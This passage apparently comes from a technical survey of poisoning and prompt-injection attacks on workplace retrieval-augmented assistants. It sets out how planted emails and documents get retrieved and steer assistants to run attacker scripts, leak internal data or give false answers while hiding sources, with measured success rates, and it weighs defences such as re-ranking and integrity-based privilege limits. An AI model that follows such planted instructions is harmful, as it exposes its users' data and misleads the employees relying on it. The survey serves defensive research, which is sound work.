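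Once the retriever returned the command, the language model often followed it. The planted document made the assistant answer "Yes" to between 10% and 100% of questions, depending on the model and the collection.

Chang and colleagues also tested assistants that can search mail, send messages and run code. They used the mailbox of a real Enron employee and ten questions that such a person might often ask, with one malicious email for each question. Emails with an optimised prefix reached the top five results in at least 98% of searches, even though the assistant often reworded the question before searching. GPT-4o then ran the attacker's script in 2% to 4% of trials when one agent did all the work, and in 72% to 80% when several agents shared it.

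These trials also complicate the complaint about tests that skip the search, because they suggest that such tests can make an attack look weaker as well as stronger than it is. When Chang and colleagues put the command straight into the input of the multi-agent system, GPT-4o ran the script in 58% of trials, a lower rate than when the system had to find the email itself. One possible reason is that the retrieved email also contained text matching the question, which made it look relevant. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, running the script in 54% of trials without the search and 36% to 42% with it.

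### What the prefix demands of the attacker

Each prefix is tailored to one question, so the attacker needs to know roughly what somebody will ask. They don't need the exact wording, because rewording the question lowered the retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections. Prefixes for 1,000 possible questions would cost about $210, but planting 1,000 documents without anyone noticing would be harder.

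The attacker also has to tune the prefix on the company's embedding model, and a write-only attacker has to guess which model that is. Chang and colleagues tested wrong guesses by tuning prefixes on each of eight models and trying them against the other seven, using FiQA, a collection of financial questions.

| Embedding model inside the target | Retrieval rate, prefix tuned on the same model | Retrieval rate, prefix tuned on another model |
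|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 100% | 90–100% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 100% | 70–90% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 100% | 70–100% |
| Alibaba text-embedding-v4 | 100% | 60–100% |
| GTE | 100% | 40–60% |
| Voyage 3.5 Lite | 100% | 30–60% |
| Contriever | 100% | 20–40% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 90% | 0–30% |

The retrieval rate averages about 61% across all 56 mismatched pairs, but it varies widely. A company that uses one of the Qwen models gets almost no protection when the attacker doesn't know its embedding model, whereas a company that uses OpenAI's model gets a good deal, with an average retrieval rate of 20%. All the results are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten questions per pair, so small differences between models mean little. Chang and colleagues suspect that a successful attack needs some knowledge of the target's embedding model, or at least a good guess.

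The prefix can also fail if it moves from the position it was tuned for. With most of the models, a prefix tuned for the start of a text still worked at least half the time when the researchers moved it further in. But with OpenAI's model, retrieval fell from 80% to almost nothing when the prefix began 20 tokens later. Some systems put a title or mail header at the front of everything they index, which moves the prefix, and a write-only attacker may not know this.

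Retrieval of planted text seems to depend less on the embedding model when the text is written in ordinary sentences. Hu and colleagues trained a language model to write short false statements that score well on three embedding models at once. Retrieval rates were close to 100% even with search systems not used in the training. But these statements were about the subject of the question, and De Stefano and colleagues' results show that such claims succeed more easily than commands.

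### How chunking breaks up a planted document

Most of the tests described so far treat the planted document as one piece, but chunking can separate the text that matches the question from the harmful text.

De Stefano and colleagues saw this in 2024 when they compared two places for text meant to raise a page's rank. Averaged over four methods, the assistant gave the false answer to 27% of questions when this text came directly before the false statement. When it came at the start of the page, the figure was 18%, about the same as with no such text.

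How often a boundary cuts a passage depends mainly on its length. If a system uses chunks of $c$ tokens that do not overlap, and a passage of $m$ tokens starts at a random point, then for $m\le c$

$$P(\text{cut})=\frac{m-1}{c}$$

Hu and colleagues used chunks of 128 tokens, which gave the most accurate answers on their data, and limited their planted text to 40 tokens. By this formula, a chunk boundary would split the planted text about 30% of the time. The best of the earlier attacks they tested used passages averaging 115 words, which is probably more than 128 tokens, so the system would nearly always split them. Many systems let neighbouring chunks overlap to avoid splitting useful passages. This also helps the attacker, because a planted passage no longer than the overlap will always appear whole in at least one chunk.

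On questions about the Harry Potter books, that earlier attack made the assistant give the false answer 54% of the time, while Hu and colleagues' attack, Confundo, did so 88% of the time. Part of the difference comes from how they prepared for chunking. During training they split each draft at a random point and scored it by its more effective half, so the language model learned to write text that still works after being split.

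When Hu and colleagues left out the training that prepares the planted text for unknown processing, the retrieval rate fell only from 100% to 91%, but attack success fell from 88% to about 60% because the damaged text was less convincing. Larger chunks reduced Confundo's success slightly, since a short planted statement then shares its chunk with more genuine text.

Chunking therefore does little to stop an attacker who can state a falsehood in one or two sentences. It may do more to stop injected commands, which tend to be longer and share fewer words with the question, but Hu and colleagues did not test those.

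Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much similarity a planted document loses when it is split into chunks. They compared the similarity score of the document's best chunk with the score of the whole document. With chunks of 128 characters, or about 20 words, the best chunk of a typical document from Zou and colleagues' attack kept only 32% of the original score, while that of a document Nie and colleagues wrote with chunking in mind kept 81%. Few companies are likely to use chunks that small, and with chunks of 512 characters, documents from Zou and colleagues' attack kept roughly 70%.

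### Keyword search

Chang and colleagues tested only retrievers that compare embeddings. Many company systems also run a keyword search, which gives a document credit for containing the words of the question, especially the rarer ones. A hybrid retriever combines the two. One common way is to rescale both scores to lie between 0 and 1 and take a weighted average:

$$\text{score}=\alpha\,v+(1-\alpha)\,b$$

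Here $v$ is the embedding score, $b$ is the keyword score, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Text that an attacker has tuned only for embeddings may share few words with the question, and its low keyword score then lowers its combined score.

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested this on 67,941 posts from a question-and-answer site about computer security. His attack used pairs of documents, and he counted a pair as retrieved only when both documents were in the top five. A retriever using embeddings alone returned both in 19 of 50 attempts. A hybrid retriever never did, at any of the three settings of $\alpha$ he tried. When he tuned the documents for both scores at once, the hybrid retriever returned both documents in all 25 attempts.

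Thornton reports a success rate of only 20% to 44% for this improved attack, but he counts an attempt as a failure if the planted documents are also retrieved for unrelated questions. Those extra retrievals might worry an attacker because they raise the risk of discovery, but they don't protect the user who asked the target question. The two experiments are also hard to compare because he ran the second on a sample of 2,000 posts, where the planted documents had less to compete with.

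An attacker who knows the question can get a planted document retrieved without any tuning. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted a single document that repeated the question and added an unrelated injected command. A hybrid retriever put it in the top ten for 100% of questions on one scientific collection and 89% on another. Each collection held only a few thousand documents, and a top ten is easier to reach than the top five that Chang and colleagues used. Still, retrievers do not return commands of this kind when they stand alone, and adding the words of the question was enough to get them retrieved.

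Keyword search thus seems to work best against text that only an embedding model would match to a query. Chang and colleagues' prefixes may be of that kind, but they say they have not tested them against a hybrid retriever. Keyword search probably does little to stop a write-only attacker who writes plainly about the right subject in the words employees use, though the attacker may not know those words. Thornton tested three planted documents written for other collections against 156,777 pages of a security company's product documentation, and none was retrieved. Three documents tuned with that system's own embedding model all ranked first or second. He attributes the failures partly to the company's distinctive vocabulary and partly to the different embedding model, but there are too few cases to separate the two.

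### Re-ranking

Some systems add a re-ranker, a second model that reads the question together with each passage on the retriever's shortlist and reorders the shortlist. This is slower than comparing embeddings but usually more accurate. A passage that only looks similar to the question may drop out at this stage.

Estimates of how much chunking and re-ranking help vary widely. In Nie and colleagues' tests, Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded for 84% to 93% of questions without either defense and 12% to 17% with both, depending on the language model and the question set. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Confundo's success rate fell only from 88% to 78%, and that of the best earlier attack hardly changed. De Stefano and colleagues tested three re-rankers, two of which made little difference. The third reduced attacks, but it also halved the number of questions that the assistant answered correctly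 when nobody was attacking it.

The kind of text may explain some of this. Nie and colleagues argue that re-rankers prefer passages that make sense by themselves and directly answer the question. Short false statements, which make up nearly all of Confundo's planted text, fit that description. Re-ranking should demote injected commands more, because a string of odd tokens followed by a command does not fit it. Neither group tested this, and Chang and colleagues list re-ranking among the things they left out.

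Nie and colleagues also wrote an attack for systems that use both chunking and re-ranking, and it succeeded for 89% to 96% of questions. Their attacker knows the target questions and has public models of the same general type as the system's retriever and re-ranker. A write-only attacker could obtain such models but would have to guess which type the system uses.

Re-rankers that aim for variety push down passages that repeat one another, which can include an attacker's near-copies. But when Sung and colleagues planted five documents per question, adding such a re-ranker did not change how often at least one planted document reached the top ten.

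### Permission trimming

Chunking, keyword search and re-ranking all affect how high a planted document ranks, but permission trimming determines whether it is searched at all. If $D_u$ is the part of the store that user $u$ may open, the assistant should search only $D_u$ when that user asks a question.

The effect on the attacker can be large. At the invented company described earlier, employees ask 40 questions a month about supplier payments, and a planted document affects 14 of the answers. If the attacker's text is instead in an email to one buyer, who asks five of those questions, the expected number of affected answers falls to 1.75 a month at the same rates of retrieval and belief.

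But trimming hides genuine documents as well. For a user who can open the planted document, there may be fewer good pages for it to beat:

$$c_k(q,D_u)\le c_k(q,D)$$

A new employee with no access to the finance team's pages might have nothing in $D_u$ that explains how to pay a supplier. A stranger's email on the subject could then reach the top $k$ with a mediocre match. This applies to systems that remove documents the user can't open before ranking the rest. If a system ranks the whole store first and filters afterwards, the planted text still has to outrank pages that the user will never see.

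None of the experiments in this section gave different users different permissions. Chang and colleagues came closest to testing a store limited to what one user can read, because they searched a single person's Enron mailbox. An email that simply copied the user's question and added a command reached the top five results in 56% to 100% of searches, depending on the command. The attacker knew the question, so the result doesn't show how often an email would be retrieved from a real mailbox if the attacker had to guess the question.

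The protection a company gets from trimming also depends on how carefully people set permissions. Trimming does nothing against text on a wiki page that all staff can read.

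## The view that the assistant's privileges are the real problem

Some people who study these attacks worry less about how often a retriever returns planted text than about what the assistant can read and do when that happens. In their view, a company that accepts mail, tickets and job applications from strangers should assume that its store will eventually contain hostile text and that somebody's question will eventually retrieve it.

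The earlier estimate of affected answers, $N\times r\times s$, needs one more factor to express this:

$$\text{expected loss} = N\times r\times s\times L$$

Here $L$ is the average loss each time the attack works. People who hold this view doubt that anyone can reduce $r$ or $s$ to zero, so they concentrate on $L$. It is much larger for an assistant that can search the finance director's mailbox and send messages than for one that can only read the staff handbook.

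### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave the problem its usual name. It describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Engineers had given the compiler permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it and the output replaced the billing records.

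Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to name such files. Checking only for the billing file wouldn't have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. The engineers added a way for a program to state whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy calls the compiler confused because it held authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Typing the billing file's name would then achieve nothing, because the customer had no token for it.

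A RAG assistant fits this pattern, except that an outsider misuses it while the employee runs it. At Tymshare, the person who ran the program was the one who misused it. The assistant searches with the employee's permissions, and the results can include a stranger's email with instructions to retrieve something that only the employee may see. This is closer to what Hardy calls the companion problem, the Trojan horse, in which a program abuses the authority of the person running it. Permission trimming doesn't prevent the attack, since the employee is allowed to open every file that the assistant opens.

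Hardy's remedy is also hard to apply to a search assistant. The employee would have to give the assistant a token for each document it may use, but people search because they don't know which documents they need.

### Secrecy rules and blind writing

Designers of military computers met a related problem in the 1970s. The Bell–LaPadula model, the standard set of secrecy rules, gives every user and file a level. Users may read files only at their own level or below, and write to files only at their own level or above. The write rule stops a program run by a general from copying secrets into a file that a private can read.

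In the university lecture notes *Foundations of Computer Security*, Young points out a gap in these rules. A corporal with no clearance can't read the war plan but can overwrite it. This is a blind write, a change to something the writer can't read. Similarly, a customer who submits a support ticket can add text to a store they can't read. Permission trimming doesn't address this either, because it only controls reading.

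Kenneth Biba proposed rules to close the gap in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. One of his examples is a database of transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, so it can't be secret, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so very few people should be able to change it. A single level can't express both requirements. Biba therefore added an integrity level, which reflects how far the system can trust a user or program, or how much damage somebody could do by corrupting a file. Writing $I$ for that level, $s$ for a user or program and $o$ for a file, his strict policy is

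$$s \text{ may read } o \text{ only if } I(s)\le I(o)$$

$$s \text{ may write } o \text{ only if } I(o)\le I(s)$$

The second rule stops the corporal. The first rule stops a trusted program from reading untrusted data, because such data could lead it to do damage on somebody else's behalf. Biba compares direct sabotage to a knife attack and indirect sabotage to poison in food. He proves that when both rules are enforced, information can never pass from one file to a more trusted one, however many programs handle it on the way.

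He also describes two looser policies. The last column below applies each policy to an assistant that the company trusts more than it trusts strangers.

| Rules | May read | May write | When a stranger's email turns up in a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | Its own secrecy level or below | Its own secrecy level or above | The assistant can read it but can't send the stranger secrets |
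| Biba, strict integrity | Its own integrity level or above | Its own integrity level or below | The assistant can't read it |
| Biba, low-water mark | Anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted thing it reads | Its current integrity level or below | The assistant can read it, but then can't change anything more trusted than the email |
| Biba, ring | Anything | Its own integrity level or below | The assistant can read it and keeps all its rights |

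Ordinary RAG assistants roughly follow the ring policy. They can read anything the employee can read, and their rights don't change afterwards. Biba warned that this policy does not protect against indirect sabotage unless the program itself checks what it reads. Language models do not perform such checks reliably.

Later researchers connected Biba's rules to Hardy's problem. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk give what they call the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks in a programming-language setting, and relate it to integrity. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) apply the low-water mark to AI agents: once a model has read untrusted text, it may no longer authorise an important action. *SPA* (2026)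 uses Bell–LaPadula to control where sensitive data may go and Biba to control which data may influence an action.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which set the command in advance so that the database treats whatever the visitor types only as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the centre, warns developers not to expect a similar fix for language models.

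He argues that a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritize the operator's instructions, or mark retrieved passages as data. These measures make an attack harder, but they don't enforce a separation between commands and data.

Others accept the comparison with SQL injection more readily. Willison named prompt injection after it because both mix trusted and untrusted text, and Narisetty and colleagues put the two in the same family of flaws. But Narisetty and colleagues also say that the fix for SQL injection depends on a formal grammar, which ordinary language lacks, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

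David C concludes that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make an attack less likely or less harmful. They should assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call, and restrict those tools with conventional software that doesn't rely on the model's judgement. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

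He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule is very close to Biba's low-water mark. After reading a stranger's email, an assistant could do only what the company would let the stranger do, which is usually very little.

David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so he recommends watching for failed tool calls. A write-only attacker can't see those failures, but the company's logs can still record each one.

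### What an outsider's text should be able to reach

Aim Labs, the research group that found EchoLeak, coined the term "LLM scope violation" to describe the attack. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, defines it as instructions from an untrusted source making a model use trusted data in its input without the user's explicit consent. He compares the email to a program with few rights that gets a more privileged program to open files for it, much as Tymshare's customer used the compiler.

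Ravia wants a narrower term than prompt injection because he thinks specific defences need specific categories. He cites the precedent of the stack overflow, a kind of memory error that engineers could guard against once they had distinguished it from similar errors. A filter that looks for suspicious wording may miss an email like EchoLeak's, which was phrased as instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system. A defence could instead look for the email's effect, which was to make the assistant select internal data for an outsider.

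"Explicit consent" is hard to apply in practice. Suppose a buyer asks the assistant whether a supplier's latest email agrees with the contract. The assistant has to use an outsider's text to decide which internal clauses to look up, and the buyer wants it to. A rule against any contact between outside text and inside data would block this request. Under a looser rule, the assistant would need a way to tell what the buyer meant to allow. Aim Labs has built guardrails around the concept, so it has an interest in other people adopting it.

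How much data an attacker can reach depends partly on choices that administrators make before the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* quotes the researchers who found GeminiJack, who explain that a company using Google's product chose which data sources the assistant could search, and the assistant then had access to them for every question. If an administrator connected a contracts folder so that the legal team could ask about contracts, an injected instruction could make the assistant search that folder while a lawyer was asking about annual leave.

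Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an assistant is exposed to data theft if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. He advises users to avoid combining all three, because nobody knows how to make a model ignore hostile instructions every time. He is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

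A workplace RAG assistant that searches both internal files and incoming mail meets the first two conditions by design. The outward channel is therefore the easiest to remove, and Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed reported flaws by closing it. But something as ordinary as an image request can serve as a channel, as it did in ForcedLeak, so closing every channel is harder than turning off email.

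His conditions cover only data theft, but an instruction to delete records or approve a refund can do damage without revealing anything to the attacker. Hardy's confused deputy covers such damage too, since the customer at Tymshare destroyed the billing records without reading them. Limits on what the assistant may change therefore matter even if it cannot send data out.

### False answers need no extra privilege

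Misinformation is the hardest case for this view, because taking away the assistant's tools doesn't help. An assistant that can only read documents and answer questions can still give an employee the wrong account number.

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) provide good evidence of this, although they named their attacks after the confused deputy. They tested Copilot for Microsoft 365 with documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. Their attacker is a dishonest employee who stores a document that colleagues and Copilot can read. Such an employee would often have access to Copilot too, but most of the attacks don't require it.

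In their main example, a saleswoman wrote a false report saying that sales of a jacket had fallen, when the genuine report said they had risen. At first, when the sales director asked about the jacket, Copilot presented both versions with links to both documents, which would probably have made him suspicious. The saleswoman then added a sentence claiming that her report took precedence over all others, and Copilot gave only the false version. When she also added an instruction not to cite the report, Copilot left out the link, so the director could no longer see who had written it. In another variant, she labelled her report confidential, and Copilot refused to answer questions about those sales, even though the genuine report was still available.

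These attacks combine a false claim with an instruction, but Copilot could follow the instruction just by doing its normal job of choosing sources and writing an answer, without opening a restricted file or sending a message.

Two more attacks used the delay between a change to the files and the update to Copilot's index. In the first, Copilot kept repeating a false report for about 42 seconds after the attacker deleted it. That is too short to help a write-only attacker, who doesn't know when anyone will ask. In the second, Copilot kept using genuine documents for nearly three minutes after they were deleted, which could expose a file shared by mistake. The attacker would have to query Copilot to exploit that.

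New documents took longer to have an effect. With 100 genuine documents on the subject and one malicious one, Copilot's answers changed after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine and 50 malicious documents, the change took almost seven minutes. RoyChowdhury and colleagues showed that the attacks were possible on a commercial product in 2024, but they did not measure how often each attack worked.

People who hold the privilege view can best reply that being believed is also a privilege. The sales director might have ignored a memo from a junior saleswoman, but he was more willing to trust an unsigned answer from Copilot. If he pasted that answer into a new report, the false figures would return to the store under his name, and Copilot could use them again even after the saleswoman deleted the original. Biba's model supports this reply because it explicitly counts supplying false data as a threat to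 integrity. Under his rules, an answer would be only as trusted as the least trusted document it draws on, so a company wouldn't let an answer based on a stranger's email decide where a payment goes.

This works best where a company can put the limit outside the assistant. If a clerk must phone the supplier on a known number before changing its bank details, a false answer leads only to an unnecessary phone call. It works less well for the many questions whose answers nobody would check. Suppose one in five retrieved chunks comes from an outsider, and the assistant reads five for each question. If the chunks were independent, the share of answers with at least one outside source would be $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%. If each of those answers carried a warning, employees would soon stop noticing it.

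### What tight limits cost

Opponents object that strict limits make an assistant much less useful. Some retrieved instructions are legitimate. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe an employee who asks for a sales summary that follows the company's guide to writing one. An assistant that ignored every instruction in a document couldn't do this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly argues that an agent may need to follow outside documentation to finish a task, and adds that some tasks require the agent to release selected sensitive information.

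Biba saw this difficulty in his own rules. He recommended the strict policy but admitted that some organisations might find it too cumbersome. The low-water mark had what he called "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could lose the right to finish its own work after reading one untrusted file. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the same problem in AI agents, whose set of permitted actions can shrink quickly as they read more. One customer email in the search results could stop a workplace assistant from updating a record.

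The measured drawbacks of restricting an assistant can be modest. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for CaMeL, a system that tracks where data came from and controls what an agent may do with it. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. But these were benchmark tasks, and the drawbacks could be greater for an assistant that reads outsiders' mail all day.

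A company can limit privileges with less inconvenience by dividing the work between assistants. One assistant could search incoming mail without being able to send anything, while another could send messages but read only documents that employees have approved. This is harder for tasks that need all of these privileges at once, such as reading a supplier's email, checking it against the contract and sending a reply. For these, a company can require the employee to approve the reply before it goes out. That preserves most of the convenience, but the protection depends on how carefully the employee reads each draft.

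## How far an attacker can steer which questions retrieve a document

The three views of this attacker differ most over how often the attacker's text is retrieved. Experiments show that an attacker who knows the subject of the questions and has a copy of the retrieval system's embedding model can write about ten passages and have at least one retrieved for many of those questions. Doing the same for questions on every subject takes far more passages.

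### Exact questions, a subject, or almost nothing

The most thorough measurements come from Ben-Tov and Sharif, who assume the attacker has the weights of the retriever's embedding model. Their attack, GASLITE, starts with a fixed message and adds a string of about 100 tokens only to raise the similarity score. It uses the weights to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the score most, tries the best candidates, and keeps those that help. It repeats this process 100 times. The finished string usually reads like a jumble of loosely related words.

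Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine embedding models on MS MARCO's 8.8 million web passages. They counted a question as reached if at least one planted passage ranked in the top ten, which is easier than ranking in the top five.

When the attacker knew the exact question, one passage ranked first every time on all nine models. The message alone never reached the top ten. Adding a copy of the question put the message in the top ten for 31% to 96% of questions, depending on the model.

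An attacker who knew only the subject had a harder task. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight subjects, including mortgages, vaccines, golf and Boston, and collected real search questions that mentioned each one. The attacker saw half of them, between 58 and 247 per subject, and had to get planted text retrieved for the other half. An attacker who knew almost nothing saw 25,000 questions on many subjects and had to do the same for about 7,000 others.

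| What the attacker knows | Passages planted | Lowest retrieval rate among the nine models | Median | Highest | MiniLM, the most downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The subject | 1 | 5% | 29% | over 99% | 12% |
| The subject | 10 | 27% | 61% | 100% | 38% |
| Almost nothing | 100 | 0.5% | 10% | 94% | 0.9% |

The highest rates all come from Contriever, a model that researchers have often used to test attacks. It ranks passages by the dot product, which, unlike cosine similarity, is not divided by the vectors' lengths. A passage with a very long embedding vector can therefore outscore others on almost any question, as long as the vector points in roughly the right direction. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider Contriever unrepresentative for this reason. When Contriever and a second version of it are excluded, the attacker who knew almost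 nothing reached between 0.5% and 19% of questions. The two most downloaded of the nine models, MiniLM and a version of MPNet, were the hardest to attack.

A write-only attacker has no sample of real questions but can use a language model to write substitutes. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this with an invented phone brand. A language model wrote 150 questions that a phone buyer might ask, and the attacker used half of them to tune ten advertisements. These reached the top ten results for 76% of the other half, even though the store also held 200 advertisements for real brands. Ten copies of the untuned advertisement reached the top ten for none of those questions. However, the same model wrote both halves, so the test questions were probably more like the attacker's guesses than real questions would be.

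The subject-level results may also overstate how well the attack works because Ben-Tov and Sharif picked each subject's questions by searching for a noun, so every test question about mortgages contained the word "mortgage". An employee can ask about payroll without using the word, as in "Why was I paid less this month?"

### Why the best single passage sits at the average

The attacker would like to maximise the number of questions for which the planted passage beats the competition level, the score it needs to enter the top $k$. Without access to the store, they can't calculate that number, so Ben-Tov and Sharif aim for the highest average similarity to a sample of questions instead. If $u_1,\dots,u_n$ are the question embeddings and $p$ is the passage's embedding, all of length one, then

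$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\cdot p=\bar u\cdot p,\qquad \bar u=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i$$

The dot product of $p$ with a fixed vector is largest when both point in the same direction, so the best passage by this measure points towards $\bar u$, the average of the question embeddings. The attacker can calculate $\bar u$ once, without knowing anything about the store.

Suppose the embeddings of a question about parental leave and a question about printer drivers are perpendicular, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A passage midway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), has a similarity of 0.71 to each. If enough legitimate documents score 0.75 on both questions to fill the top $k$, the retriever returns the passage for neither. With four perpendicular questions, the similarity to each falls to 0.5, and with $n$ questions it is $1/\sqrt{n}$.

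An attacker can sometimes do better by aiming nearer to one question instead of at the average. In the example with two questions, a passage at (0.9, 0.44) would beat the legitimate documents on parental leave but lose to them on printer drivers, whereas a passage at the average would lose on both. But an attacker who doesn't know the competition level can't tell that they need to give up one question to win the other.

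Real questions about one subject cluster together, which helps the attacker. If every pair among $n$ questions has the same similarity $\rho$, a passage at their average has a similarity to each of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With $\rho=0.6$, this gives 0.84 for four questions and 0.78 for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.77. One passage could then outrank documents scoring 0.75 on every question in the group, however large the group was. In real groups, some questions are far from the average, which is one reason a single passage usually reached fewer than half the questions on a subject.

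Some embedding models also place all texts within a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy. Similarity scores are then high for all texts, including legitimate documents. The attacker's untuned message had an average similarity to unrelated questions of 0.69 on a model called E5, compared with 0.02 on MiniLM, but it still never reached the top ten on E5. Even so, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that attacks tended to work better on models with more anisotropy. They suggest that the attacker needs fewer passages to cover the questions when they occupy a smaller region, but they leave open whether anisotropy is the cause.

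They also checked whether better-tuned passages would have reached more questions by calculating the results for imaginary passages with embeddings exactly at the averages, which real text may be unable to match. For attacks on a subject, GASLITE achieved most of the success of these imaginary passages. Better tuning towards the same averages would therefore add fairly little, and an attacker who wants to reach more questions mostly needs more passages.

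### Covering many subjects

An attacker with several passages has to decide which questions each one should target. Each possible passage covers the questions for which it would enter the top $k$, and the attacker wants the few passages that together cover the most questions. This is a set-cover problem.

Starting with the passage that covers the most questions may not give an attacker the best total coverage. Suppose there are six questions and the attacker can plant two passages. One possible passage would be retrieved for questions 1 to 4, another for 1, 2 and 5, and a third for 3, 4 and 6. An attacker who plants the first passage can cover only five questions by adding either of the others, while the second and third together would cover all six.

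Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best choice is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method works in every case. This gives a company little protection, because an approximate answer is enough for an attacker. They sort the sample questions into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and aim one passage at the average of each group. This generally did better than methods that take the largest set first, even though those methods used information from the store that the attacker wouldn't have.

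A more basic problem is that a write-only attacker doesn't know what the sets are, because the sets depend on the question log and the store.

Research on getting a document retrieved for questions the attacker doesn't know goes back to Zhong, Huang and colleagues, who published *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* in 2023. They too grouped questions with k-means, and they tuned a passage for each group by swapping tokens. They found the Contriever retriever highly vulnerable and showed that passages tuned on one set of questions could also work on another.

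When Ben-Tov and Sharif reran this older attack with 100 passages, fewer than 6% of MS MARCO questions retrieved any of them. One weakness was that the attack tuned a sequence of tokens, whereas an attacker can only plant text. Different token sequences can produce the same text, so when the embedding model split the planted text into tokens again, it often got a different sequence from the one that had scored well. GASLITE discards candidates whose tokens change in this way.

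GASLITE's passages also worked on sets of questions they weren't tuned on. Those tuned on MS MARCO's general questions worked particularly well on collections limited to finance or science. Employees of one company probably ask about fewer subjects than people searching the web, so the results for an attacker who knows almost nothing may understate the risk to a company that uses the embedding model the attacker tuned for.

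### Guessing the questions from a document

In MIRAGE, Chen and colleagues' method, the attacker lacks both the sample of real questions and the access to the retriever that GASLITE's attacker has. They have to guess the questions from a public source document.

A language model first lists the factual claims in the document. It then plays six kinds of reader, from a novice who wants definitions to an analyst who wants exact figures, and writes three questions per claim in each role. The roles come from David Ellis's 1987 model of how people look for information. The attacker works some of these questions into a false version of the document, then revises it for up to 20 rounds.

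The guesses were usually close to the test questions. When the attacker targeted one fact, the real question had an average similarity of 0.82 to the guesses written for it, compared with 0.43 for the nearest set of guesses written for something else. When the attacker targeted a whole document, the figures were 0.69 and 0.45.

| Collection | Documents in the store | Target | Retrieval rate (top five) | Success given retrieval | End-to-end success |
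|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical literature | 40,100 | One fact | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| Financial reports | 2,110 | One fact | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| News events | 3,110 | One fact | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Biomedical literature | 40,100 | Whole document | 40.2% | 46.8% | 18.8% |
| Financial reports | 2,110 | Whole document | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
| News events | 3,110 | Whole document | 89.7% | 17.5% | 15.7% |

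The last column is the product of the two before it. Chen and colleagues calculated their success rates using only the trials in which the retriever returned the planted document. They don't state this, but their reported rate of 78.34% matches 593 of the 757 retrieved cases and can't come from any whole number out of the 1,000 trials. They also left the rate undefined for attacks with no retrievals.

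The whole-document results, between 16% and 19% end to end, are a better guide to what a write-only attacker can do than the much higher single-fact results. In the single-fact experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the language model the correct answer from the benchmark and asked it to generate questions that would produce that answer. The attacker therefore knew which fact the user would ask about, though not the wording. In the whole-document experiment, the attacker knew only that the question would be about the document.

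Good guesses account for much of the retrieval rate. Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler attack, which pasted some of MIRAGE's guessed questions above a false document. For whole documents, this attack placed the false document in the top five results in 32%, 43% and 93% of trials on the three collections, close to MIRAGE's results. The attack by Zhong and colleagues, adapted to use the guesses and a surrogate retriever, did slightly better than MIRAGE at retrieval. But the assistant adopted its false claims in only 12% to 26% of the cases where the document was retrieved, because tuning for similarity had damaged the text.

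MIRAGE also showed a trade-off between retrieval and persuasion. In the biomedical single-fact test, a document revised only for retrieval reached the top five 80% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 61% of those cases. When Chen and colleagues also revised the document to be persuasive, it reached the top five 76% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 78% of those cases. End-to-end success rose from 49% to 59%.

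Different search systems also retrieved MIRAGE's prose at similar rates. With whole documents from the biomedical collection, the retrieval rate was 40% with embeddings alone, 38% with a hybrid retriever and 37% with re-ranking.

All these rates apply only to questions about the source document. At an end-to-end rate of 17%, the assistant would give about seven wrong answers a month if employees ask 40 such questions a month, and about one every three months if they ask two.

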